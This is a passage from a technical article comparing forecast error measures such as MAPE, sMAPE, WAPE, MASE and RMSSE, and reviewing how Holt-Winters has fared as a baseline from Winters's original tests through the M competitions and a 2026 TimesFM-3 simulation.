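Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either the measure or the quantity they should forecast, such as the mean. In the latter case, the measure should be one that is minimised, on average, by forecasting that quantity. Researchers who insist on MAPE can apply this to the baseline by scaling the Holt-Winters forecasts by a constant chosen to minimise MAPE on the fitting data. They can then check how much of the new method's lead remains. Reporting the average signed error is even simpler, and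 would show if the winning method's forecasts were 20% too low.

### When the bias is small

The size of the bias depends on how uncertain sales are at the time of the forecast. The table gives the results for lognormal sales.

| σ | Best forecast for MAPE, compared with the mean | Expected MAPE when forecasting the mean | Lowest possible expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% lower | 8.1% | 8.0% |
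| 0.2 | 5.8% lower | 16.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% lower | 26.1% | 23.6% |
| 0.5 | 31.3% lower | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| 1.0 | 77.7% lower | 197.2% | 68.3% |

At a σ of 0.1, a forecaster gains almost nothing by aiming low, and a difference of two percentage points between methods can't come from this bias alone. When σ is above about 0.75, a forecast of zero has a lower mean absolute percentage error than a forecast of the mean. The bias depends only on how uncertain sales are, so it isn't large for a product whose sales triple every December if that peak is predictable.

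The bias hardly matters for national totals, large product groups and steady best sellers one month ahead. It matters much more for single products in single shops, and it grows with the horizon because uncertainty does, so a comparison that is fair at one month can favour low forecasts at twelve. Combining products reduces the bias when their ups and downs offset each other. In the two-product example, the best forecast for MAPE was 65% below the mean for each product. For the total, it was 33% below when sales were independent, 11% below when one product tended to sell well while the other sold badly, and 58% below when the two tended to rise and fall together.

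Symmetric variation also reduces the bias towards low forecasts. One of the processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated has normally distributed values with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Even for someone who knew only those two figures, the best forecast for MAPE would be about 99.9, and a gap of 0.1 from the mean should not decide how methods rank.

MAPE can also favour a forecast that is too high, though only relative to the mean. Suppose a café bakes ten loaves a day and sells all ten on 95% of days, but only one on the rest. Expected sales are 9.55, while the best forecast for MAPE is 10. MAPE gives the bad days more weight than their frequency alone would, but still less than half the total. Long lower tails like this are unusual in sales data, except where a product often sells out.

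MAPE can also rank methods fairly on uncertain sales if they all forecast the same statistic, such as the mean. Comparing additive with multiplicative Holt-Winters, both fitted by squared error, is less of a concern than comparing either with a network that outputs medians. This may be one reason *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, found only small differences between the rankings from common measures.

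A low forecast is sometimes the right one, for instance when unsold stock spoils. Hyndman thinks the importance of symmetry depends entirely on the problem, so he doesn't find the long debate about it very useful. But MAPE lowers the forecast by an amount that depends on uncertainty, not costs. At a σ of 0.5 it favours a 31% cut for both fresh fish and screws, even though screws keep for years and the shop loses a customer when they run out.

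## Other measures for comparing forecasts across series

Most alternatives to MAPE also use the absolute error of each forecast but divide it by something else. They all give similar results on easy data. For example, a product sold 69, 88, 81 and 120 units in the four quarters of its first year and 75, 96, 88 and 130 in its second. In the third year, which is the test period, Holt-Winters forecasts one quarter ahead, as in the worked example, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the second year.

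| Quarter | Actual | Holt-Winters | Size of error | Seasonal naive | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | 104 | 106.3 | 2.3 | 96 | 8 |
| 3 | 99 | 97.2 | 1.8 | 88 | 11 |
| 4 | 140 | 143.8 | 3.8 | 130 | 10 |
| Average | | | 4.1 | | 11.0 |

MAPE is 4.0% for Holt-Winters and 10.7% for the seasonal naive forecast.

### sMAPE

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual and the forecast:

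sMAPE = (100% ÷ n) × the sum of |yₜ − ŷₜ| ÷ ((yₜ + ŷₜ) ÷ 2)

In the first quarter, Holt-Winters misses by 8.4 units. Dividing that by 85.8, the average of 90 and 81.6, gives an error of 9.8%. Over the year, sMAPE is 4.1% for Holt-Winters and 11.3% for the seasonal naive forecast.

According to Hyndman's history of the symmetric MAPE on Hyndsight, Armstrong proposed the measure in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE" to remove the bias towards low forecasts. Makridakis published almost the same formula in 1993 as the "symmetric MAPE". He and Hibon used it in the M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000, and the M4 competition used it again in 2018.

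Published definitions of sMAPE differ in where they take absolute values, which matters when a forecast is negative. If sales are 10 and the forecast is −12, Armstrong's formula gives −2,200%, Makridakis's gives 2,200%, and a 2004 version by Chen and Yang gives 200%. Some M3 forecasts were negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions. Flores's version also gives values half as large as the others, so an sMAPE of 10% in one paper can equal 20% in another.

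sMAPE is symmetric if the forecast and the actual change places. A forecast of 150 against sales of 100 and a forecast of 100 against sales of 150 both score 40%. It is not symmetric for a given sales figure, as Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, pointed out. If sales are 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. The gap widens with the error: a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 66.7%. The claim that sMAPE treats positive and negative errors equally still appears in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

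Hewamalage and colleagues warn that sMAPE may therefore select methods that forecast slightly too high. Whether it does depends on the distribution of sales. For the roll of a die, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is 4, above the average of 3.5. For lognormal sales, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is the median, which is below the mean (12% below when σ is 0.5).

When sales are zero, symmetric MAPE gives every positive forecast an error of 200%, whether the forecast is 0.1 or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want testers to state how they handle that case. In 2017, Suilin introduced a version that sets a minimum value for the denominator. With zero sales, a forecast of 0.1 then has an error of 33%, but a forecast of 1 still has an error of 182%, and a forecast of 100 has an error of 199.8%.

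Hyndman's 2025 article in *Foresight* opened a special feature on the measure. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed another modified version, meant for both series with large values and series with many zeros, as long as no actual or forecast is negative. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, replied that forecasters should simulate how any measure behaves in a variety of situations before relying on it.

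Even in a simple check of this kind, the ordinary sMAPE gives a lower error to a forecast of zero than to one that is exactly right on average. Suppose a product sells 0.5 units a week on average, its sales follow a Poisson distribution, and the software counts a correct forecast of zero as no error. Forecasting zero every week gives an sMAPE of 79%, while forecasting 0.5 gives 153%.

sMAPE has had defenders. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the major measures, finds none superior to all the others, and prefers sMAPE and mean squared error for reporting results. The 200% limit also stops one bad month from dominating the average. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, are therefore too harsh when they write that sMAPE solves none of MAPE's problems.

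### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the errors and divides once, by total sales:

WAPE = the sum of |yₜ − ŷₜ| ÷ the sum of yₜ

The absolute errors of the Holt-Winters forecast add up to 16.3 units in a year when the product sells 433, so its weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is 3.8%. The seasonal naive forecast has a WAPE of 10.2%. "Weighted" means that each period's percentage error counts in proportion to its sales. WAPE can still be calculated when a month has no sales, because that month's error is included in the total.

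To calculate WAPE across several products, a forecaster can divide the total absolute error by total sales, or calculate WAPE for each product and average the results. The two approaches can rank methods differently. In the first section's example, one product sells 2,000 units and another sells 30. Method A's forecasts are off by 100 and 15 units, and method B's by 80 and 30. B has the lower pooled WAPE (5.4% against 5.7%), but A has the lower average WAPE (27.5% against 52%).

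| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled WAPE | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Average of the two products' WAPEs | 27.5% | 52% |

The large seller dominates the pooled figure, as it does the average error in units, so a method can forecast hundreds of slow products badly with almost no effect on its score. Pooling also needs a common unit. Converting everything to money provides one but gives expensive products more weight.

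If the test period is a single month, WAPE for one product is the same as MAPE, including the bias towards low forecasts. As total sales in the denominator cover more months and products, they vary proportionally less, and the forecast with the lowest expected WAPE approaches the median. WAPE is undefined if nothing sells in the test period, which can easily happen when the period is short and the product sells slowly.

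Total sales can also be a poor guide to sales in a particular month. Suppose two products each sell 100 units in January, and each forecast is 10 units too low. One sells 1,200 units over the year, but sales of the other collapse and total 400. The January error adds 0.8 percentage points to the steady product's WAPE and 2.5 to the other's.

Like MAPE, WAPE is higher for slow sellers even when the forecasts are as good as possible. Tichy, of Blue Yonder, examined forecasts his company supplied to the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's and found that their accuracy scores depended mainly on how fast the products sold.

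### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides by how far wrong a naive forecast would have been in the fitting data:

MASE = average absolute error in the test period ÷ average absolute error of the naive forecast in the fitting data

For a seasonal product, the seasonal naive forecast is the fairer scale. In the quarterly example, its errors in the second year were 6, 8, 7 and 10 units, an average of 7.75. Holt-Winters had a mean absolute error of 4.1 units, so its MASE is 4.1 ÷ 7.75 = 0.53. If the scale is the plain naive forecast, which repeats the previous quarter, the average error is 25.9 units and the MASE of the same Holt-Winters forecasts is 0.16. Readers can't interpret a MASE without knowing which scale the author used.

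The scale is in the same units as the error, so MASE, like a percentage, has no units. Sales of zero in the test period cause no problems. MASE can be calculated from a single forecast per series, and it is undefined only if sales never changed in the fitting data.

A method can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast in the test period. In the example, the seasonal naive forecast itself has a MASE of 1.42, because sales grew faster in the third year than in the second. MASE also depends on the horizon, because the plain naive scale uses forecasts one period ahead. If a series follows a random walk, errors grow with the square root of the horizon, so even the best possible forecast nine periods ahead has a MASE of about 3. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this makes scores from different horizons hard to compare. A scale based on naive forecasts at the same horizon would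 fix this, but it is harder to compute and explain.

Short or unusually stable histories cause a worse problem. Suppose a new product sells 50, 50, 51 and 50 units before the test period. The absolute errors of the naive forecast are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. If a forecast then misses by 10 units a month, its MASE is 15. In a group of 100 products where the other 99 have a MASE of 0.8, this product raises the average to 0.94. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found such outliers in data from a consumer-goods manufacturer whose products had histories of very different lengths.

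The scale is fixed before the test period begins, so the median has the lowest expected MASE, just as it has the lowest expected absolute error. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that the median matches the best forecast for squared error only when the distribution is symmetric. If a product sells nothing in more than half of all weeks, the median is zero.

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) squares the errors instead:

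RMSSE = √(average squared error in the test period ÷ average squared error of the naive forecast in the fitting data)

In the quarterly example, RMSSE with the seasonal naive scale is 0.61 for Holt-Winters and 1.43 for the seasonal naive forecast. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, so RMSSE does not favour forecasts of zero for slow sellers. The table gives the expected scores for the Poisson product that sells 0.5 units a week, over a long test period and with the plain naive scale.

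| Measure | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 100% | 121% |
| MASE | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| RMSSE | 0.87 | 0.71 |

WAPE and MASE can favour a forecast of zero sales over a forecast of expected sales. RMSSE ranks the two correctly for a firm that needs to know expected sales, and it suits Holt-Winters fitted by squared error. However, one promotion or data error can dominate the score, because a miss of 100 units counts as much as a hundred misses of 10. Like MASE, RMSSE can also be inflated when past sales varied little.

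The M5 competition, which used Walmart sales, scored methods by a weighted RMSSE. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) describes the weights. The data had 12 levels, from single products in single stores up to total sales, and each level received a twelfth of the weight. Within a level, each series was weighted in proportion to its dollar sales, so a product with 1% of the dollar sales at its level had 0.083% of the total weight. This weighting lets large sellers dominate the score again, but by design and according to dollar sales rather than units.

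The M4 competition scored methods by an overall weighted average, which divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive2, a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality, and averages the two ratios. If a method has a sMAPE of 12% against 14% for Naive2 and a MASE of 1.6 against 1.9, the ratios are 0.86 and 0.84, and the score is 0.85. The score is easy to read, but no single forecast is best for both measures.

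Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues argue that almost all known measures rank forecasters incorrectly on intermittent series, and propose several new ones. In 2014, Kourentzes suggested comparing each forecast with average sales up to that point instead of sales in a single period. This suits Croston's method, which forecasts an average rate of demand rather than the timing of the next sale.

### Errors relative to a baseline

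Researchers who use Holt-Winters as a baseline mainly want to know whether a new method beats it. They can put that comparison into the measure by dividing the new method's average error by that of Holt-Winters over the same test period:

relative MAE = mean absolute error of the method ÷ mean absolute error of the baseline

If a new method misses by 3.0 units on average in the quarterly example, its relative MAE is 3.0 ÷ 4.1, or 0.74, so its average error is 26% smaller than that of Holt-Winters. The seasonal naive forecast has a relative MAE of 2.7. Relative MAE has no units, and a product that is hard to forecast is hard for both methods.

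The ratio makes every competing method look better if the Holt-Winters baseline has poor starting values or an automatic ETS model misses the seasonal pattern. Both methods also need the same forecast origins and horizons. Because the median minimizes expected absolute error and Holt-Winters usually forecasts the mean, a ratio of root mean squared errors is fairer than a ratio of MAEs when sales are skewed.

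Some measures take the ratio for each period instead. Armstrong and Collopy compared measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*. They recommended dividing each absolute error by that of the naive forecast and taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. But sales come in whole units, so the naive forecast is often right, and the ratio then requires dividing by zero.

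A geometric mean over single periods also gives little weight to rare, very large errors. Davydenko and Fildes compare two example methods with the same average squared error. One makes many small errors and a few huge ones, while the other's errors follow a normal distribution. The geometric mean of the ratios is about 0.69, so the method with the huge errors looks about 31% better.

Two forecasting methods can be compared across products by calculating a relative MAE for each product, which is one method's MAE divided by the other's, and taking the geometric mean of these ratios. With an arithmetic mean, the result can depend on which method is the baseline. If method A has half the error of method B on one product and twice the error on another, the average ratio is (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. If A is the baseline instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and B looks 25%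 worse than A. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

An ordinary average of ratios therefore favours whichever method is in the denominator. Davydenko and Fildes show that MASE has this fault too, because averaging it over all forecasts amounts to taking an ordinary average of relative MAEs with the naive forecast as baseline. Their own measure, the average relative MAE, is

AvgRelMAE = exp((n₁ ln r₁ + … + nₘ ln rₘ) ÷ (n₁ + … + nₘ))

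where r is a product's relative MAE, n is its number of forecasts and m is the number of products. Take three products with relative MAEs of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5, where the first two have 24 test months each and the last has 6. AvgRelMAE is 0.90, so the new method's errors are about 10% smaller than the baseline's. The ordinary average of the three ratios is 1.07.

Davydenko and Fildes applied AvgRelMAE to 412 household and personal-care products. The manufacturer's staff had changed 4,779 monthly forecasts made by its software, and the original forecasts were the baseline. AvgRelMAE was 0.90, so the changes reduced the error by about 10% on average. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of products at each end gave 0.89, which suggests that a few unusual products did not produce the result.

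In a geometric mean, one nearly perfect result can outweigh many poor ones. If a method's relative MAE is 0.01 on one product and 1.3 on nine others, AvgRelMAE is 0.80, although the method is worse than the benchmark on nine of the ten products. An MAE of zero on any product makes the whole measure zero or undefined. Leaving out extreme values helps when there are many products. Davydenko and Fildes found that the measure is slightly biased when each product has only a few test forecasts.

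*A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) limits the effect of extremes in another way. It divides each of the method's errors by the sum of that error and the baseline's, which gives a number between 0 and 1, then averages these numbers and converts the average back into a ratio. With the seasonal naive forecast as baseline, Holt-Winters scores 0.33 in the quarterly example, compared with a relative MAE of 0.37. This limit also hides large errors. If the baseline misses by 10 units, a miss of 10 counts as 0.5 and a miss of 1,000 as 0.99. Chen and colleagues report that their measure did as well as or better than others, but some of their tests used artificial series chosen to expose the faults of existing measures.

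A simpler option is to count how often a method comes closer to actual sales than Holt-Winters does. The M3 competition reported such counts. Outliers can't distort them, but they ignore the size of the errors, so a method can score 90% by being one unit closer in most months, even if it is hundreds of units further off in the rest. On intermittent series, two methods often make the same forecast, so a score below 50% may only reflect many ties.

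### The log accuracy ratio

The log accuracy ratio is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by actual sales, ln(ŷ ÷ y). It is 0 for a perfect forecast, +0.69 for a forecast of twice actual sales and −0.69 for a forecast of half. Forecasters usually square the ratios before averaging them, so forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor are penalized equally.

Tofallis proved that a model fitted by least squares on this measure predicts the geometric mean of sales. For the product that is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units, expected sales are 100, the geometric mean is √(50 × 150) = 86.6, and the best forecast for MAPE is 50. The measure therefore removes much of MAPE's bias, but not all of it. For lognormal sales with a σ of 0.5, its best forecast is 12% below the mean, compared with 31% for MAPE. A firm that adds up such forecasts to plan its total purchases will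 buy too little.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so several forecasting competitions, including one on restaurant visitors, added 1 to both the forecast and the actual. A forecast of 1 against sales of 0 then has the same error as a forecast of 201 against sales of 100, because both ratios are 2 after adding 1. For the Poisson product that sells 0.5 units a week, the best forecast under this measure is 0.37. This is much better than zero, but it is still 26% below expected sales.

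For organisations that insist on percentages, Davydenko and Fildes suggest the geometric mean of the absolute percentage errors. It limits the influence of huge percentages, but it fails when sales are zero or when any forecast is exactly right.

### Bias beside accuracy

None of these measures shows whether the forecasts are generally too high or too low, because they ignore the signs of the errors. Dividing the sum of the signed errors by total sales shows this bias as a share of sales. In the quarterly example, the Holt-Winters errors were +8.4, −2.3, +1.8 and −3.8, which add up to 4.1 units, or 0.9% of sales, so the forecasts were slightly too low overall. The seasonal naive forecast was 10.2% too low, the same as its WAPE, because it was too low in every quarter.

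A measure of bias makes forecasts of zero easy to spot, since they are 100% too low. But bias can't replace a measure of accuracy, because a forecast that is 50 units too high one month and 50 too low the next has no bias over the two months.

Errors also cancel across products and places. If a firm's forecasts are 20% too high in the north and 20% too low in the south, and sales are equal, the firm's overall bias is zero even though the northern warehouse is overstocked and the southern one runs out. Kazemzadeh and Naderi therefore report bias separately for each series and horizon, with positive values for forecasts that are too high.

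### What each measure needs, rewards and breaks on

| Measure | What it needs | Forecast it rewards | What it breaks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | Positive sales and forecasts | Depends on the distribution; the median if sales are lognormal | Zero sales, where every positive forecast scores 200% |
| WAPE | A common unit, if pooled | Close to the median over a long test period | Products of very different size, if pooled; mostly zero sales |
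| MASE | A history in which sales vary | Median | Short or calm histories; mostly zero sales |
| RMSSE | A history in which sales vary | Mean | Short or calm histories; a few very large errors |
| AvgRelMAE | A sound baseline and several test forecasts per product | Close to the median | A zero or nearly zero error on any product; mostly zero sales |
| Squared log accuracy ratio | Positive sales and forecasts | Geometric mean | Zero sales, unless the forecaster adds a constant |
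| Bias | A stated sign convention | Any forecast that is right in total | Errors that cancel |

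## How Holt-Winters has performed as a baseline

Relative error measures depend as much on the baseline as on the method under test. A good baseline takes little computation, needs little human judgement, follows published instructions that others can repeat, and is hard to beat. Holt-Winters takes little computation and is well documented, but it needs more judgement than people often assume. How hard it is to beat depends on the data and on how carefully the researcher sets it up.

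### Cost, convenience and use

Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 months each. On one processor core, seasonal naive took 2.8 milliseconds per series, automatic ETS 107 and automatic ARIMA 2,370. At those rates, forecasts for 10,000 products would take 28 seconds with seasonal naive, 18 minutes with ETS and about six and a half hours with ARIMA. Holt-Winters is a single model, so it should be quicker than automatic ETS. Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds on 12 processor threads, so computing time doesn't rule it out, but the licence for its weights forbids commercial use.

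Anyone can program Holt-Winters from the equations in Winters's paper, and many statistical packages include it. But the packages differ in their details, and the user has to supply the season length and choose the version.

Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, cite a 1982 survey by Carbone and Armstrong in which forecasters rated accuracy, ease of interpretation, cost and ease of use as important.

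A rough guide to how often people use Holt-Winters comes from Gardner's 2005 review, which lists 66 applied studies of exponential smoothing published since 1985. At least 14 of them ran ordinary Holt-Winters, on data such as ambulance calls, mail volumes, electricity demand, truck sales and IBM's product sales. Gardner remarked that researchers rarely used seasonal methods even though most of the data were seasonal. (This is a count of published research, and firms' own systems may differ.)

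Gardner judged that exponential smoothing gave reasonable accuracy in all but seven of the 66 studies. One of the seven was the IBM study, in which several ARIMA models beat Holt-Winters. Gardner thought a damped trend would have done better on those data, but the researchers did not try one.

### Winters's three products

Winters compared his method with two simpler ones in forecasting sales of the cooking utensil, the can of paint and the excavated cellars. The first used average sales over the last two periods. The second multiplied average sales over the last full year by a seasonal factor, which was revised once a year. The table gives each method's typical error, in units, when forecasting one period ahead.

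| Method | Cooking utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, best weights for each product | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Holt-Winters, one shared set of weights | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |
| Last year's average times a seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| Average of the last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |

With its best weights, Holt-Winters had errors 6%, 14% and 16% below those of the better competing method. This comparison favors Holt-Winters, because Winters tuned its weights on the scored periods and the competing method had no weights to tune. With the shared weights, the lead falls to 4%, 12% and 2%. That comparison is fairer, although Winters chose the shared weights on the same data too.

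Two other shared sets of weights also beat the rival on all three products, and seven more beat it on two of the three, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. But the test covers only three products, and the paint series has just 18 scored periods. Winters also didn't test a seasonal naive forecast.

Holt-Winters also needed less storage than the better rival, which kept the last 12 sales figures and 12 seasonal factors for each monthly product.

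None of these methods was very accurate in absolute terms. Even with the best weights, the typical error of Holt-Winters was 31% of average sales for the utensil, 38% for the paint and 26% for the cellars.

### Chatfield and the Box-Jenkins models

In the 1970s the main rival to Holt-Winters was the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies each series and chooses an ARIMA model for it. Newbold and Granger (1974) and Reid (1975) each compared methods on more than 100 economic series. Box-Jenkins forecasts were more accurate than Holt-Winters on about two-thirds of them.

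Chatfield argued that these comparisons were unfair. The researchers ran Holt-Winters automatically, with the multiplicative version on every seasonal series, but used human judgement to choose the Box-Jenkins models. He found it remarkable that Holt-Winters still gave better forecasts for about a third of the series.

To see whether applying Holt-Winters more carefully would have given better forecasts, he obtained seven of Newbold and Granger's series on which Box-Jenkins had been clearly more accurate. On the six seasonal series, the mean squared error of Box-Jenkins had been 30% to 60% lower. He could find no property that the seven series shared, so he had no rule for predicting when Box-Jenkins would be more accurate. But simple changes often improved the Holt-Winters forecasts. For television licences, for example, dropping the seasonal pattern improved them by more than the 30% to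 40% by which Box-Jenkins had been better.

The series of government bond yields shows how a small restriction can decide a comparison. It has no season, and its level wanders. The naive forecast beat Chatfield's standard Holt-Winters run, and an ARIMA model did better still, with a squared error 31% below that of the Holt-Winters run. The ARIMA model turned out to be simple exponential smoothing with an α of 1.36, above the usual maximum of 1, which makes the forecast go past the latest figure. If the forecast was 5.0% and the yield came out at 5.5%, the next forecast is 5.68%. This suits a series in which one rise tends to follow another. When Chatfield set the starting trend to zero and let α exceed 1, his Holt-Winters program produced exactly the same forecasts as the ARIMA model. Newbold and Granger had kept α between 0 and 1.

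Chatfield could compare his improved Holt-Winters forecasts for the six seasonal series only with his own automatic ones, because Newbold and Granger's models and error figures no longer existed. He therefore did not show that a carefully run Holt-Winters beats Box-Jenkins. He had also chosen series on which the automatic version did badly, and these probably had more room for improvement than most.

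He advised using automatic Holt-Winters when there are hundreds or thousands of series to forecast, and a hand-adjusted version for individual series in which trend and season dominate. He thought Box-Jenkins worth trying when random variation is large, provided there are at least 50 observations. The advantage of Box-Jenkins over Holt-Winters shrank at longer horizons.

### The M competition

Makridakis and colleagues published the M competition, the first of their large forecasting competitions, in 1982. Its 1,001 series included the data Gardner and McKenzie later used for testing. The organisers ran Holt-Winters and also ran Holt's trend method on seasonally adjusted data, so the two ways of handling seasonality can be compared.

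Gardner, in one of the seven outside reviews that Armstrong and Lusk collected, saw little difference between Holt-Winters and the sophisticated methods on seasonal series, and recommended it for such series wherever simplicity mattered. Most comparisons gave Holt-Winters a small lead over Holt's method on seasonally adjusted data. McClain had pointed out in 1974 that, in theory, Holt-Winters should do worse, because a single unusual December could distort its December factor for years, whereas seasonal adjustment averages over several years at once. Gardner found no sign that this problem hurt accuracy.

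He also saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins anywhere in the competition, which contradicts the results from the 1970s. Geurts, another reviewer, suggested that Newbold and Granger might have used an inferior version of exponential smoothing, or series that happened to suit ARIMA models. Chatfield's bond yields support the first explanation, at least for one series. Geurts also suggested that the competition's analyst might not have found the best Box-Jenkins models.

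The organisers' simple average of six methods, mostly forms of exponential smoothing, was a stronger competitor and had the best average ranking at every horizon up to 12 periods. It beat each of its components on MAPE, but Holt-Winters matched it on the median percentage error and beat it on mean squared error. Gardner thought the average wasn't worth the trouble of maintaining six methods, while Geurts thought its performance was the competition's main finding.

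Newbold objected to the whole design because, in 22 of the 24 approaches, the organisers fed the data to a computer and took whatever forecasts came out, which he thought no sensible forecaster would do. The objection is reasonable for someone forecasting one important series, but it applies less to a firm with thousands of products, where Holt-Winters is most often useful.

### M3, M4 and M5

The later competitions moved away from Holt-Winters in its original form. The table shows which kinds of exponential smoothing the organisers used.

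| Competition | Series | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| M (1982) | 1,001 | Holt-Winters; other forms on seasonally adjusted data |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Holt-Winters; other forms on seasonally adjusted data |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | Simple, Holt and damped-trend smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, and their average |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840, from Walmart | Automatic ETS for each product in each store, added up |

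The Theta method, which looked new at the time, won M3. Gardner cites later work by Hyndman and Billah showing that it is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a constant trend added. He also reports that the damped trend, which beat automatic selection on the 1982 data, beat it again on the yearly and quarterly M3 series.

Results for an adaptive version of additive Holt-Winters show the risk of relying on one set of data. Mentzer and Gomes let the level weight change every period, setting it equal to the size of the latest percentage error, capped at 1. Their results on the 1982 series were the best anyone had reported. Taylor then tested the same method on the 1,428 monthly series from M3, and it was the worst form of exponential smoothing he tried on every error measure he used. Gardner could not explain the contradiction.

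In M4, the Comb benchmark averaged the forecasts from simple, Holt and damped-trend smoothing. Smyl's winning method combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network. Ebrahim and colleagues rescored the published forecasts on 1,000 of the monthly series and also scored methods they ran themselves. The table uses the competition's overall weighted average, in which Naive2 scores 1 and lower is better.

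| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Second-placed M4 entry, a weighted combination | 0.831 |
| Smyl's winning entry | 0.848 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.900 |
| Comb | 0.911 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 |

Smyl's entry was about 7% better than Comb on this sample, and automatic ETS was about 1% better. These are small gains for much more work. The sample includes only long series, with at least 120 months of history each, and the order of the top entries differs from the official result.

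M5 is the competition closest to a shop's real problem. It covered daily sales of Walmart products, many of which sell nothing on most days, and the teams could use prices, promotions and calendar events. The exponential-smoothing benchmark used none of this information. According to the organisers' published results, 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark, and the winner's error was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's. The winning method averaged several LightGBM models.

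Most teams failed to beat exponential smoothing, which needs only past sales, so it was a demanding baseline. But the best teams beat it by a much wider margin than in M4, probably because they could learn from thousands of related products and from outside information. Because of M5's weights, the 22.4% figure mostly reflects results for large sellers. Neither result tests Holt-Winters directly, because automatic ETS could choose a model without seasonality for any product.

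### The 2026 simulation with TimesFM-3

Pretrained models complicate this kind of comparison, because they may have been trained on the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. They therefore generated new series, which no model could have been trained on.

The researchers simulated series from nine known processes. Two have a 12-month season, and one of these is additive Holt-Winters itself. Others include a series whose level jumps partway through, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 months), 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 months. They wrote down the methods, measures and hypotheses before making any forecast. The methods were seasonal naive, Theta,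 automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA, TimesFM-3, and the average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts.

The older methods were given the season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the numbers. MASE was the main score, which suits TimesFM-3's median forecasts. Using the mean of the model's predicted distribution instead of the median changed its score by no more than 0.01, except on the intermittent series and those with a jump in level.

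On the series generated by additive Holt-Winters, the average MASE was:

| Months of history | Seasonal naive | Automatic ETS | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 96 | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

With four years of data, automatic ETS was 9% more accurate than TimesFM-3, and with longer histories the two were about equal. With two years, automatic ETS had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive, even though the data came from its own family of models. This happened because its selection step chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series. Ebrahim and colleagues had expected the older methods to have their largest advantage with two years of data, but they found the reverse.

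They did not run Holt-Winters on its own, but it would probably have come much closer to seasonal naive.

The other seasonal process is an ARIMA model whose seasonal pattern drifts. Here Ebrahim and colleagues ran automatic ETS in two software packages, StatsForecast for Python and forecast for R, on the same series:

| Months of history | Seasonal naive | ETS in StatsForecast | ETS in R |
|---|---|---|---|
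| 24 | 1.03 | 3.60 | 3.95 |
| 48 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 2.41 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

The packages agree fairly well except at 96 months, where the StatsForecast error is more than twice the R error. StatsForecast's search settled on a seasonal weight close to zero, so its seasonal factors barely changed while the true pattern shifted. R found a high weight that fitted the data much better. Both programs used their default settings and the same selection criterion, so a researcher who ran only StatsForecast would have had no obvious reason to suspect a fault.

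Across the 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16, automatic ARIMA in 10, seasonal naive in 4 and automatic ETS in 2. TimesFM-3 was also the steadiest, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while the error of automatic ETS was as much as 3.50 times that of the best method. But automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the drifting seasonal series with at least 48 months of data.

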